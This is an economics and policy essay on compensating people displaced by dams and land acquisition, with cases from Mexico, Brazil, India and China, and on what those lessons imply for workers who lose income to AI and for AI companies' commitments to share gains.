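In 2002 the Mexican government wanted 3,000 hectares at San Salvador Atenco for a new Mexico City airport. It set a low price without consulting the farmers, who resisted for about a year. When police arrested ten of their leaders, villagers blocked a highway and took fifteen officials hostage. The government released the leaders and raised its offer roughly sevenfold. By then the farmers no longer wanted to deal, and the government cancelled the airport. Both offers were for the same land, so at least one did not reflect its value. Communities with less power to resist would presumably have had to accept the first offer.

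An accurate market price can also be too low. It reflects what willing sellers accept, and a family that wasn't selling probably valued its land at more. Economists can try to measure the difference by asking people what payment they would accept. Pearce describes a survey in Madagascar, where a planned national park would restrict villagers' use of a forest. The forest products they stood to lose had a market value of $91 per household, but the villagers asked for rice worth $108. People who expect to be paid have a reason to exaggerate, so Pearce suggests using such surveys to supplement an ordinary inventory of what families own.

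Project budgets can make compensation look more generous than it is. Cernea examined many budgets that governments had submitted to the World Bank. They seemed to set aside large sums per displaced family, but up to 70 or 80 per cent of the money was for replacing roads, bridges, government buildings and other public property.

Delay then reduces what the payment can buy. China's earlier projects made no allowance for inflation, and if prices rise by 10 per cent a year, a payment that arrives five years late has lost 38 per cent of its value. Land prices can rise even faster, because many displaced families look for fields in the same district at once, or because the project makes nearby land more valuable. At Kpong, a hydroelectric project in Ghana, people's assets and numbers changed between the survey and the move, so the planners underestimated what people would need.

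### An invented household

This household is invented, but each of its problems is common. It earns 100 a year: 60 from its own titled land, 25 from grazing and gathering on common land, and 15 from hired work on a neighbour's farm. The project pays 600 for the titled land, ten times its annual earnings. By the time the money arrives, the price of similar land has risen by half, so the household can buy only two-thirds as much land.

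| Source of income | Before, per year | Payment | After, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titled land | 60 | 600 | 40 |
| Common land | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Hired work | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 600 | 40 |

The household has lost 60 a year, even though the project's accounts show that the household received the full assessed value of its property. Better valuation would fix only part of the problem. If the project had paid 900, the new price of the land, the household would again earn 60 a year from farming, but it would still be 40 short because nobody paid for the lost grazing or wages. It might find some hired work in the new place, though the neighbour who used to employ it has probably had to move too.

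At the new price, land that earns 1 a year costs 15, so replacing the whole income of 100 with land would take 1,500, two and a half times what the household received. A project with large enough benefits could afford that, but planners who budget only 600 won't find out whether their project could.

### Cernea's case for investment

The World Bank and many governments have promised to restore displaced people's livelihoods and, if possible, improve them. Cernea thought that paying for lost assets could never meet that promise, however well officials did it. Compensation, as he defines it, gives people back the value of what the project took, so at best it leaves them where they started.

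Part of his argument is about time. In a second invented case, incomes in a valley grow by 3 per cent a year, and a family loses five years of growth because of the move. If it then gets assets equal to its old ones and its income resumes growing at 3 per cent, it will always be about 14 per cent poorer than if it hadn't moved. To catch up, its income has to grow faster than 3 per cent for a while, which takes extra investment in, say, irrigation, training or a business. Pearce made the same point with a diagram, and added that replacing the assets is enough if the community wasn't growing or if the disruption is very short.

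Cernea also pointed out that governments already invest in people who move by choice. John Eriksen compared 18 World Bank projects in Ghana, Brazil, India, China and Indonesia, pairing schemes for volunteers with schemes in the same country for people who had to move. The volunteers kept what they owned at home and got free land, tools, tax holidays and often training. The displaced people were paid for what they had lost but got no investment. Governments presumably treated volunteers better because they had to persuade them to come, but that hardly makes the difference fair.

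China provides the best evidence that the more expensive approach can work. In a World Bank evaluation of resettlement at large dams, the Chinese cases cost about $24,000 per family. Officials arranged jobs and timed the move to fit them, and incomes nearly doubled. As at the Three Gorges, China's rapid growth probably explains part of the rise.

### What the economists replied

Pearce accepted most of the evidence but drew a milder conclusion than Cernea. He thought displaced people should receive a range of support, including replacement assets, lost income for the whole period of adjustment, and the extra investment they need to catch up. If compensation means all of that, it can restore a livelihood, and Cernea was attacking only very bad compensation. Pearce blamed the World Bank's borrowers for ignoring good guidelines more than he blamed the guidelines. To a large extent the two men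 disagreed about what "compensation" means, but the definition matters when a finance ministry decides how much to budget.

Several of Cernea's complaints are also about how compensation is delivered, such as late payments, theft by officials and recipients who aren't used to handling cash. The same officials would run an investment programme and could waste that money too. At Hirakud the government built whole settlements that most of the displaced people didn't want to live in. This objection doesn't apply to the rest of his case, which concerns the 40 a year in the invented household that no payment was ever meant to cover.

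Ravi Kanbur, a development economist at Cornell who had worked at the World Bank, traced how his profession came to accept the compensation principle, which can approve a project even if the losers receive nothing. Economists hoped that gains and losses would even out over many projects, but Kanbur thought this plainly failed for big dams, so by economists' own logic somebody should pay the losers.

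He wrote that most economists would rather count a poor person's loss more heavily than a rich person's gain. In the earlier example of a dam that brings farmers 100 and costs the valley 40, doubling the weight on the valley's loss still leaves a net gain of 20. Tripling it turns the gain into a loss of 20, so the dam should not go ahead unless the farmers compensate the valley. The World Bank put such weights into its operational manual in 1980. Ten years later, Ian Little and James Mirrlees, two economists who had helped develop the method, reported that staff had hardly ever used them. The Bank was under pressure to lend, and project analysts who reported bad results would not have won promotion.

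Kanbur also raised a problem that neither weights nor compensation can remove. Even after a government has done its best, some poor people will probably end up worse off. If it cancels the project to protect them, other poor people will miss out on its benefits. Cernea agreed that refusing every project with losers would be a mistake.

### When a safety net can replace compensation

Kanbur proposed combining compensation for particular projects with a general safety net for anyone whose income falls too low, whatever the reason. Because the safety net requires neither a list of affected people nor proof that a dam caused their losses, it also helps people the project's planners overlooked. He argued that a stronger safety net reduces the need for elaborate project-specific compensation and lets a country accept more useful projects without ruining anyone. The country should rely on the safety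 net where tailoring compensation to each person harmed would be too costly. Specific compensation remains necessary where one identifiable group bears a large loss, such as people whose homes a reservoir will flood.

A safety net would not fully replace the invented household's lost income. If the state guarantees every household at least 50 a year, this one gets 10 on top of its remaining 40. It is no longer destitute, but it has still lost half its income for a project that made other people richer. If the guarantee were only 35, it would get nothing. Kanbur was aware of these limits and saw safety nets and compensation as complementary. Cernea welcomed the idea but doubted it would be enough.

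### Who counts as a loser from AI

The last steps of compensation may be easier for people who lose work to AI than they were for displaced farmers. Rich countries already have tax records and bank details for most households, and in 2020 the United States sent pandemic payments to millions of people within weeks. The harder step is the first, working out who has lost out. Suppose an insurer with 100 claims clerks starts to use AI. It dismisses 10, doesn't replace 20 who leave over the next three years, and moves 5 into lower-paid jobs. The 10 have a good claim to compensation, unless the insurer would have dismissed them anyway. The claim of the 5 looks weaker, though they may lose more over their lifetimes. The 20 people the insurer would have hired as replacements don't know that they would have been hired.

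A scheme that paid only for losses caused by AI would also distort the evidence, because workers would have a reason to blame AI for any redundancy and AI companies would have a reason to deny it.

Deciding who should pay is just as hard. Pearce thought that the people who benefit from a dam should cover the cost of resettlement through the price of its electricity or irrigation water. The insurer's savings might go to its shareholders, to customers through lower premiums, or to the company that sells the AI, so a tax on AI companies alone could miss most of the gain. Taxes also change how much people work and what employers pay, which creates new winners and losers. *Generalized Compensation Principle* (Tsyvinski and Werquin, 2017) shows mathematically how a government could design a tax reform that offsets the gains and losses from an economic disruption, allowing for these effects. The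 government would still need to know roughly what each group had gained or lost.

### Sixty years of Trade Adjustment Assistance

In 1962, the US Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who lost their jobs because of imports. A group of workers, their union or their employer had to petition the Department of Labor, which checked whether trade had contributed importantly to the layoffs. In later years, workers who qualified could get free retraining and up to about two and a half years of income support. Some older workers whose new jobs paid less could also get part of the difference in pay.

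The programme reached few of the people it was meant to help. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared areas more and less exposed to Chinese imports. For every extra $1,000 of imports per worker, government payments rose by about $58 per person. Only 23 cents of that came from Trade Adjustment Assistance. The rest was mostly medical benefits, pensions, disability payments and other general programmes. The general safety net therefore provided nearly all the extra support, as Kanbur's argument would suggest, but the $58 was still small beside the fall in earnings.

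Evaluations disagree about how much Trade Adjustment Assistance helped its participants. Ronald D'Amico and Peter Schochet summarised the main official study in *The Evaluation of the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program* (2012). The study matched participants with similar unemployed workers who had not taken part. In the fourth year, participants were still earning about $3,300 less than these workers, and the estimated net cost to society was nearly $54,000 per participant. Participants had to look for work in the recession that began in late 2007, just as many were finishing their training. The matching may also have missed differences between the groups, for example if workers with good job prospects didn't apply.

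Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) uses a better comparison. The Department of Labor assigned petitions to investigators more or less by chance, and some investigators approved many more than others, so some workers got help while others in much the same position didn't. Over ten years, workers the programme accepted earned about $50,000 more in total than those it turned down. The yearly gain shrank to nothing by the end of the decade, so the programme seems to have helped people through a bad period without permanently raising their pay. Hyman's result deserves more weight because his design deals with the differences between applicants more convincingly than matching does.

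Wage insurance also looks promising. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied a program that topped up workers' pay if their new job paid less, but only if they were 50 or over. Workers just old enough to qualify found work sooner and earned more over the following years than those just too young. The researchers estimated that the payments covered their own cost.

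Results for retraining in general depend on the kind of training. In a large experiment with the main federal employment programmes, *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Kenneth Fortson, Dana Rotz and colleagues, 2017), one-to-one help from staff raised people's earnings. Also offering them money for training had no measurable further effect within 30 months. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Lawrence Katz, Jonathan Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed trials of programmes that train people for particular industries with strong demand. Participants earned 14 to 39 per cent more in the year after they finished. But those programmes screened applicants, and can only prepare people for jobs employers are still trying to fill.

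Congress had often renewed Trade Adjustment Assistance as part of a bargain over trade agreements. In 2022 there was no such bargain, and Congress let the programme lapse. From 1 July the Department of Labor could no longer approve new groups of workers, although those it had already approved kept their benefits. Hyman's evidence that the programme worked had been available for four years by then.

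### Amodei's proposals

In a June 2026 essay, Dario Amodei asked the government to promise support to people who lose income because of AI. According to an Associated Press report carried by WBOC, he wanted better data on the jobs that AI displaces and incentives for employers to keep people in work. If AI reduces the demand for labour more permanently, he favoured "mechanisms such as universal basic income", funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains. The capital gains tax would fall on the insurer's shareholders as well as the AI company's, but not on the customers who pay less for their policies.

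Anthropic published a policy framework alongside the essay, with responses that increase as national unemployment rises. The first level is 5 per cent, the second 10 per cent, and the third an "unprecedented" rate that the company didn't specify. At the third level it expects the country to need more permanent support, and its options include a basic income and ways for the public to own a share of the wealth that AI creates. Unemployment was 4.3 per cent at the time. In an American labour force of about 170 million people, a rise to 5 per cent would leave another 1.2 million unemployed, and a rise to 10 per cent nearly 10 million more than at the time.

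Trade Adjustment Assistance never solved the problem of proving why a particular person lost a job. Using the unemployment rate as a trigger avoids that problem because nobody has to prove the cause. American unemployment reached 10 per cent in 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI, and people needed support then too. The trigger would also release more money as jobs became harder to find, which is when losing one costs most.

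The unemployment rate misses many losses, however, such as when someone takes a new job at two-thirds of the old pay. When Anthropic published its framework, young Americans' employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had already fallen, yet the national rate was still below the first threshold. A trigger based on the worst-hit occupations or age groups would catch such losses earlier, but would also raise some false alarms. Anthropic also has an interest in where the thresholds are set, since it could have to pay the tax.

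Anthropic committed an initial $200 million of its own money to an Economic Futures Research Fund, not to people who lose their jobs. The fund is supposed to pay for trials and evaluations of public policies that the company thinks promising, but the announcement gave few details. The money is a substantial research budget, though it would come to only about $33 each if divided among the 6 million American workers whom Manning and Aguirre identified as both exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt. Congress had been paying for Trade Adjustment Assistance for more than half a century before Hyman's study appeared, but trials of wage insurance or retraining that start now could produce results before many more people need such programs.

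## What made governments and lenders keep their word

Trials can show which kinds of help work, but somebody still has to pay for that help, and a dam builder has less reason to pay once the dam is built. Suppose a builder has borrowed 1,000 at 10 per cent, and resettling the families on the site properly would cost 80. If the families can stop work for a year, the delay costs the builder 100 in interest, so promising them 80 is cheaper. Once the reservoir has filled, the families have no work left to stop, and the builder saves 80 by breaking the promise. A promise made before construction is therefore worth little unless somebody can enforce it afterwards.

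The farmers displaced by Brazil's Itaparica Dam bargained unusually hard. Their unions began protesting when construction started in 1979. *Development Follows Devastation from Brazilian Dam* (de Queiroz, 2014) describes crowds of up to 5,000 people who blocked roads and occupied the construction sites, sometimes for days. In 1986 the farmers published a manifesto whose title gave the time they had left, "eleven months before the flooding". The state power company, Chesf, signed an agreement on 6 December. According to *Articulando políticas de reestruturação para o Sistema Itaparica*, by Polo Sindical, the union federation that led the protests, the farmers were occupying the site that day and work had stopped.

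Chesf promised each family a new house, up to six hectares of irrigated land, and monthly payments until its first harvest there. The reservoir filled in 1988. Irrigation equipment began to arrive in 1993, at first in only three of the 12 farming areas, and reached six more over the next five years. In 2014 one 60-year-old farmer was still waiting. In 2022 the federation complained, in Polo Sindical's *Contextualização histórica do empreendimento Itaparica*, that one scheme was still unfinished and that most families had no legal title to their plots. Chesf was also trying to hand the worn-out pumps and canals over to the farmers and the local councils.

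The farmers still won far more than people displaced by earlier dams on the same river, many of whom got nothing. By 2010 Brazil had spent 85 per cent as much on resettling them as on building the power station, and a government agency credits the working schemes with raising the incomes of 4,910 families. The monthly payments probably helped, because each year of delay cost Chesf money. But the World Bank's *Involuntary Resettlement* (2000), a review of eight dam projects by the Bank's own evaluators, judged the resettlement a costly failure. The evaluators expected it to cost almost $200,000 per household, while families who took cash and left got about $5,000. The farmers had enough power in 1986 to win a generous promise, but it wasn't a practical one. Much of the land was sandy, and according to the federation, Chesf's own studies had found it unsuitable for irrigation.

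### The World Bank and the Narmada

A lender can solve part of the timing problem, because it pays out a loan in stages and can stop paying if the borrower breaks its word. In 1980 the World Bank became the first international organisation to adopt rules on resettlement. The rules required borrowers to avoid displacing people where they could, give displaced people some of the project's benefits, and leave them at least as well off as before. The Bank added rules on tribal people two years later.

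The World Bank approved Sardar Sarovar, the disputed dam on India's Narmada river, without the proper resettlement plan that its rules required. The 1985 loan agreements did contain 16 conditions on resettlement, according to the Bank's *Project Completion Report* (1995). The Bank also let deadlines pass. India was due to deliver an environmental plan by December 1985 but did not deliver one until August 1993.

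The Narmada Bachao Andolan (Save the Narmada Movement) organised protests in the valley, and allied groups lobbied the governments that fund the World Bank. Japan withdrew its loan for the turbines. In 1991 the Bank's president commissioned an independent review under Bradford Morse, a former head of the UN Development Programme. At a press conference the following June, recorded in the World Bank's *Morse Commission and Environmental Defense Fund Press Conferences* (1992), Morse said that the project had put engineering and construction ahead of people and the environment. He recommended that the builders halt construction and the Bank "step back".

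The Bank's managers accepted most of the findings but wanted to keep pressing India for gradual improvements. In October Morse and his deputy, Thomas Berger, wrote to the Bank's president, accusing the managers of misrepresenting the review to the board and using it to support the same gradual strategy it had found to be a failure (Sardar Sarovar Independent Review, 1992). Gujarat's government attacked the review itself, arguing in *No Cancelling Tomorrow* (1992) that the findings would condemn the hopes of millions of people. The scheme was meant to bring water to about 30 million people in drought-prone areas.

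The World Bank's board gave India until 31 March 1993 to meet a list of targets. On 29 March India asked the Bank to cancel the remaining $181.5 million of the loan. Wade (2011), in *Muddy waters*, calls this the first time the Bank had ended an agreement on environmental or resettlement grounds, although formally India cancelled the loan. The unspent money was about 3 per cent of the estimated $5.6 billion cost of the whole scheme, so India could afford to do without it. By then the dam was half built.

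India's Supreme Court then became the main enforcer. The movement sued in 1994, and in October 2000 the court let construction continue, but only in step with resettlement, as India's Ministry of Water Resources later told parliament. The movement's *Summary of the Judgment dated 15.3.2005 of the Supreme Court* describes a stricter ruling, under which everyone affected at one height had to be resettled before the dam could go any higher. This helps with the timing problem because the builder can't finish the dam without resettling the families at each stage. But the rule depends on honest certificates, and a judicial commission later found that middlemen had arranged fake land sales for displaced families in Madhya Pradesh. India completed the dam in 2017.

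The campaign failed to stop the dam but changed what displaced people received. In 1985 planners counted 10,758 affected families, and ten years later the official number was 41,014. Part of the increase came from better surveys and population growth, and part from including landless families and treating adult sons as separate families. Tribal people who farmed government forest without title could now claim land as if they had owned it. Thirty years on, the families resettled in Gujarat were mostly better off than the neighbours who had stayed behind. In 1993 the Bank also created an Inspection Panel, to which people harmed by its projects can complain directly.

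### Did the rules improve anything?

The World Bank was slow to find out whether its resettlement rules were working. *Early Experience with Involuntary Resettlement* (1993), by the Bank's evaluators, found that staff had "seldom applied" the rules in India, the country with the most resettlement projects. Few completed projects in any country had income data, although the rules made incomes the main test. Incomes had risen at two of the four projects the evaluators studied in detail, but all four had begun before the rules existed.

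World Bank evaluators later reviewed 50 large dams and judged 90 per cent of them acceptable under the policies in force when they were approved, but 26 per cent under the newer, stricter ones. The difference reflects the change in policies, not any change in the lives of the people living near the dams.

The World Bank's *Involuntary Resettlement Portfolio Review* (2014) examined 59 projects approved between mid-2004 and mid-2009. Restoring incomes was relevant to 43 of them, and reviewers rated the results satisfactory in 17, unsatisfactory in two and unknown in 24. The success rate was 89 per cent among projects with a known result, but across all 43 it could be anywhere from 40 to 95 per cent, depending on how the unknown projects turned out. The unknown cases may not be mostly failures, since the reviewers noticed that the files tended to discuss a borrower's abilities only when something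 had gone wrong. The Bretton Woods Project's figure of 61 per cent unknown is for relocation, where the result was missing in 27 of 44 relevant projects.

Only ten of the 59 files contained any monitoring report by the borrower. The Bank specialists who reviewed the files still rated the Bank's supervision satisfactory in 51 projects. It's hard to see how supervision could have been satisfactory when the supervisors didn't know what had happened to the displaced people.

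Publicity did more than the findings alone to make the Bank respond. According to Human Rights Watch, the Bank finished the first part of this review in May 2012 and the second in June 2014, but published neither until March 2015. ICIJ (2015) reports that the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, admitted "major problems" five days after its reporters sent the Bank detailed questions. Kim promised to fund reviews properly and to strengthen the staff who work on the rules. In a joint letter, 85 organisations and experts replied that the plan did not address the failures the review had found.

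The current standard has applied to new projects since October 2018. A borrower may take land only after it has made compensation available and, where people have to move, resettled them. For projects with a large impact, an outside auditor must check the results at the end. On paper, these rules address both the taking of land before people are compensated or resettled and the missing records, but there is still little evidence on how families have fared under them.

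The strongest evidence that enforcement helped comes from the Upper Krishna dams in southern India, which displaced about 240,000 people. In an earlier loan agreement for irrigation in the same state, the government had promised displaced farmers land but gave them none. The World Bank suspended its Upper Krishna loans in 1992 and again in 1995. Afterwards, compensation rose close to market prices, settlements almost ended the need to sue, and incomes began to recover after a long decline. This is one case with no comparison group, and India's economy was also growing faster by then. But the suspensions were the obvious new pressure on officials who had ignored the same promises for years.

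Koenig reviewed the wider research in 2001 and concluded that the rules had improved some results, such as avoiding unnecessary displacement and replacing land. She thought they still failed many people because they treated the displaced as poor but overlooked that they were also politically weak. That fits the pattern in India, where dams raised poverty most in districts with a history of landlords. In *Development's Displacements*, Vandergeest, Idahosa and Bose (2007) also found a considerable gap between strict policies and practice in most of their case studies.

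### What commitment changed in China

Before 1980 China's government expected displaced people to sacrifice themselves for the state. By the 1990s the Bank's evaluators considered China the best of the six countries they compared. At the Shuikou Dam, officials planned to put 74 per cent of the displaced people back into traditional farming. There was too little land, so they developed fish farms, orchards and small factories, and 75 per cent took other work. Incomes were back to their old level by 1994 and had risen 44 per cent by 1996, almost twice the growth among people who hadn't moved. At Yantan, a much poorer and more remote area, the government handed out grain until incomes reached its target.

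The evaluators attributed the difference mainly to commitment and capacity. Chinese officials treated jobs and incomes as part of the project, and local leaders had a stake in the outcome. In India, a resettlement post could be an unwanted two-year assignment. In several countries, monitoring tended to stop when the Bank left.

The evaluators probably gave commitment too much weight, because it is easy to see commitment in a programme that has already worked. They also had only eight projects, and Shuikou lay near a booming coast. Yantan is better evidence because it lacked that advantage. China's local governments also controlled land and could allocate jobs, which most governments can't do. Still, the 2014 review reached a similar result with a larger sample. It found that the borrower's capacity best predicted success, and that writing the resettlement plan before rather than after the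 Bank approved the project made little difference.

### India's land law of 2013

India eventually wrote its own protections. A colonial law of 1894 let the government take land for almost any public purpose, and the government increasingly used it to take land for private companies. In 2007 police killed 14 villagers at Nandigram in West Bengal during protests against a planned chemical hub. The following year Tata Motors abandoned a nearly finished car factory at Singur, in the same state, after farmers refused to accept the loss of their land. Parliament replaced the 1894 law in 2013.

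Under the new law, a private company needs the consent of 80 per cent of the affected landowning families before the government can take land for it, and a public-private partnership needs 70 per cent. The government needs no consent for its own projects, which include most dams, though in designated tribal areas it must ask the village assembly. Officials must also carry out a social impact assessment with public hearings, and independent experts can recommend dropping the project. Labourers and tenants who have worked in the area for three years count as affected, which corrects one of the worst gaps in older schemes, but they have no vote on consent. For irrigation and hydropower projects, the government must complete resettlement six months before it floods the land.

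The price formula starts from recorded land sales nearby. In rural areas officials multiply that value by a factor between 1 and 2, then double the result because the owner has no choice about selling. Buyers in India often record a lower price than they paid, to save tax. Suppose a field is worth 100 but similar sales are recorded at 50. The owner gets 200 with a factor of 2, but only 100 with a factor of 1, because the doubling then only makes up for the false records.

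In December 2014, when the law had been in force for a year, the next national government tried to weaken it with an emergency decree that exempted industrial corridors, rural infrastructure and some other projects from the consent and impact assessment rules. Farmers' groups and the opposition fought the decree, and the government let it lapse in August 2015. The states then made many of the same changes with less publicity. India's constitution lets a state depart from a national law on land acquisition if the president assents, and the president acts on the national government's advice. Gujarat passed its own exemptions in 2016, and Tamil Nadu, Telangana, Maharashtra and others also loosened the rules. Several states set the rural factor at 1.

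A law can bind an official who has already promised land to a particular village, but it binds future legislatures much less. The law's defenders won in 2015, when the change was national and widely watched. But the farmers whom a state exemption will hurt usually don't know yet that a road or factory is coming, so they have less reason to protest.

### Who can enforce an AI company's promise?

The history of dams suggests asking who can enforce a promise, when they can enforce it, and how much it would cost the company to keep it. The AI companies' missions are weak on all three counts. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Only shareholders with a substantial stake, generally 2 per cent, can sue over whether its directors have weighed the public benefit properly, so a clerk who loses a job to AI has no standing.

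The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (*What's In A Name?*, November 2026). Six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). Auditors could supply the kind of records that the World Bank lacked for decades. But these steps address safety, not who shares in the gains, and they cost little compared with what the companies spend on computing. The government can still use contracts or new laws to pressure a company that backs out, but a person harmed by that decision can't.

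OpenAI once made a much more expensive promise. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit but couldn't raise enough money that way. In 2019 it created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. If AI produced extraordinary wealth, most of it would belong to a charity with a duty to humanity.

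The promise weakened well before any investor came near the cap. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the cap on investors' returns would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025, which would double it in under four years. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed becoming an ordinary public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would hold shares but lose control. Former employees, charities and others objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, examined the plan. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the nonprofit would keep control. The restructuring it completed that October still removed the cap, as eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control* reports.

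In return the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025), who chairs OpenAI's board, valued this stake at roughly $130 billion and argued that the foundation now has a direct path to large resources before AGI arrives. He also said that the more the company succeeds, the more the stake will be worth (Nolan 2025, *At long last OpenAI has restructured into a for profit company*). OpenAI also needed the money, since the Japanese investor SoftBank could have cut its $30 billion investment to $20 billion if the company hadn't converted.

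Whether the foundation got a good deal still depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. For simplicity, the table uses an invented figure of $1,000 billion for the total that the old caps would have let investors take before the nonprofit received anything.

| Total paid to all owners, $ billion | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 130 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 260 |
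| 1,351 | 351 | 351 |
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 1,300 |
| 20,000 | 19,000 | 5,200 |

If OpenAI becomes a very successful ordinary company, the shares are much better for the foundation. If it captures a large part of a transformed economy, the cap would have been worth several times more. The cap was insurance for the future that OpenAI's mission describes. The foundation has rights to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would recover part of the difference. However, the rising cap would have shrunk the nonprofit's part, and a company with a strict cap might never have raised enough money to reach the bottom rows.

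EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) values the foundation's shares at $140.2 billion and its share rights at $26.8 billion at the end of 2025. The foundation gave away about $41 million that year, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held, although it had held the new shares for only two months.

The attorneys general had power over OpenAI for the same reason that the farmers at Itaparica had power over Chesf. OpenAI needed their agreement, and delay put billions of dollars at risk. They used that power to keep the nonprofit in control and to obtain safety commitments that they can still enforce. Nobody with similar power defended the cap on investors' returns. The cap would have started to cost investors money only after OpenAI had become immensely profitable, and OpenAI gave it up before then, when it needed those investors.

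Another such moment may come before OpenAI goes public. Catherine Bracy, who campaigned against OpenAI's original restructuring plan, points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026) that a special class of share lets the foundation control OpenAI's board even if it sells its whole stake. After such a sale, the foundation would have no direct claim on the profits. Bracy wants the Securities and Exchange Commission, which reviews companies before they sell shares to the public, to look into the arrangement. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026*), so regulators have more time to decide what to ask for. The company has also discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake (The American Bazaar, 2026, *OpenAI discusses 5% government stake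 ahead of planned IPO*).

### When labour loses its value

Two works from 2025 argue that most people could lose their bargaining power as displaced farmers do, only more slowly. *The Intelligence Curse*, by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, starts with countries that depend on oil money. Their governments don't need a productive population for revenue, so they have less reason to educate people or listen to them. If AI did most of the valuable work, governments could also fund themselves by taxing AI companies, and companies would have little reason to train or keep staff.

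In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue more broadly that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people to run. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and each group can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaces them, people may keep their votes but lose this less visible check. The losses also reinforce one another, because companies that grow richer can lobby for rules that let them replace more people. Ordinary competition is enough to cause this even if AI obeys its owners, since a firm or country that insists on using people falls behind one that doesn't.

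Some historical evidence supports their view. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) that governments imposed very high taxes on the wealthy mainly around the two world wars, when they were conscripting other citizens to fight. The evidence from oil is weaker. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that oil-rich countries tend to be less democratic, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found no such effect. Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and kept them afterwards.

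Pensioners are a counterexample. They do little paid work, yet they are among the most powerful voters in rich countries, and governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. Drago and Laine could reasonably answer that pensioners live among workers who expect to retire themselves, and that governments granted pensions when they needed workers' labor. Even so, a right can outlast the bargaining power that won it, at least for several decades.

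Labour may also keep its value. If even a modest part of the work still needs people, that part could become scarce and well paid, and the workers who do it could still strike. So far AI seems to have reduced hiring of some young office workers, which is far from making workers unnecessary. The argument is therefore a warning about very capable AI, and its strength depends on how much of the economy such AI can take over.

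Tribal farmers in India's Narmada valley mattered little to the national economy, yet their campaign won them land and recognition that earlier displaced people had not received. They had help from allies abroad who could vote for the governments funding the World Bank, and from a court willing to rule against the state. But if AI weakened nearly everyone's position at once, fewer people might still have the power to help.

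People who take this possibility seriously have a reason to seek binding commitments now, while companies still need staff, customers, investors and official permission. But it is hard to know what to ask for. The farmers at Itaparica bargained for irrigated plots in 1986, and a generation later some were still waiting for water, on land that may never have been suitable for irrigation. Nobody knows how large the gains from AI will be, so a fixed sum agreed today could easily be far too small, or more than a company can pay.

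## Sharing the income instead of paying for the loss

Benefit-sharing gives affected people a continuing part of a project's income, on top of payment for what they lost. If that part is a percentage, the payment rises and falls with the gain. Suppose a dam costs a valley 40 a year. Full compensation is 40 a year whether the dam earns 100 or 1,000, while a tenth of the dam's income would be 10 in the first case and 100 in the second. A share alone is therefore too risky for a family that has just lost its fields, because it may not cover the loss if the dam earns less than planners forecast.

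Michael Cernea argued for sharing the income in *Compensation and benefit sharing* (2008). Construction budgets rarely cover the investment he thought displaced families needed, but a dam earns money for decades afterwards, so its owner could pay for that investment out of income. Several governments have tried versions of this, with very different results.

### Royalties in Brazil

Brazil's 1988 constitution entitled states and municipalities to part of the income from hydropower on their territory, and a 1989 law turned this into a royalty. The owner of a large hydropower station now pays 7 per cent of the value of its electricity, at a reference price that the national regulator sets. A small part goes to the federal water agency. Since 2018 municipalities have received 65 per cent of the rest, divided mostly according to how much of their land the reservoir covers. If a station produces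 electricity worth 100 million reais, its owner pays 7 million, of which municipalities receive about 4 million.

The royalty began at least five years after the Tucuruí reservoir filled in 1984, too late for the people the reservoir displaced. At newer dams, payments begin as soon as the station sells power. But the money goes to the municipal government, which has no duty to spend it on displaced families, and a family that has moved to another municipality may get none of it. Fishing towns downstream receive nothing under the formula because they lose catches but no land.

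The evidence on what the towns gain is discouraging. *The local socio-economic impacts of large hydropower plant development in a developing country* (de Faria, Davis, Severnini and Jaramillo, 2017) found that Brazilian counties with new hydropower stations did better at first, but the advantage faded within about 15 years. Brazil pays similar royalties on oil. *Do Oil Windfalls Improve Living Standards?* (Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels, 2013) found that towns with oil income reported spending much more on schools, health and housing, but household surveys showed little improvement. Some of the money was probably wasted or stolen, which can happen to royalties under a weak mayor as easily as to any other revenue, even though they are easy to collect.

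### Yearly payments in China

Since July 2006, China has entitled every rural person moved for a large or medium-sized reservoir to 600 yuan a year (about $75 at the time) for 20 years. Local officials can spend the money on village projects instead, but they are supposed to pay individuals where possible. The scheme covered about 23 million people at the start, which implies a cost of nearly 14 billion yuan a year. Electricity users pay for it through a surcharge of less than one fen (a hundredth of a yuan) per kilowatt-hour.

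Spreading the cost over the whole grid has an advantage over a royalty on each dam, because many old reservoirs store water for farms or hold back floods and earn almost nothing to share.

The government had set aside small sums from power sales since the 1980s, but families who moved for the Sanmenxia Dam on the Yellow River in the late 1950s waited nearly fifty years for the yearly payment. Many of the people who moved died before it began.

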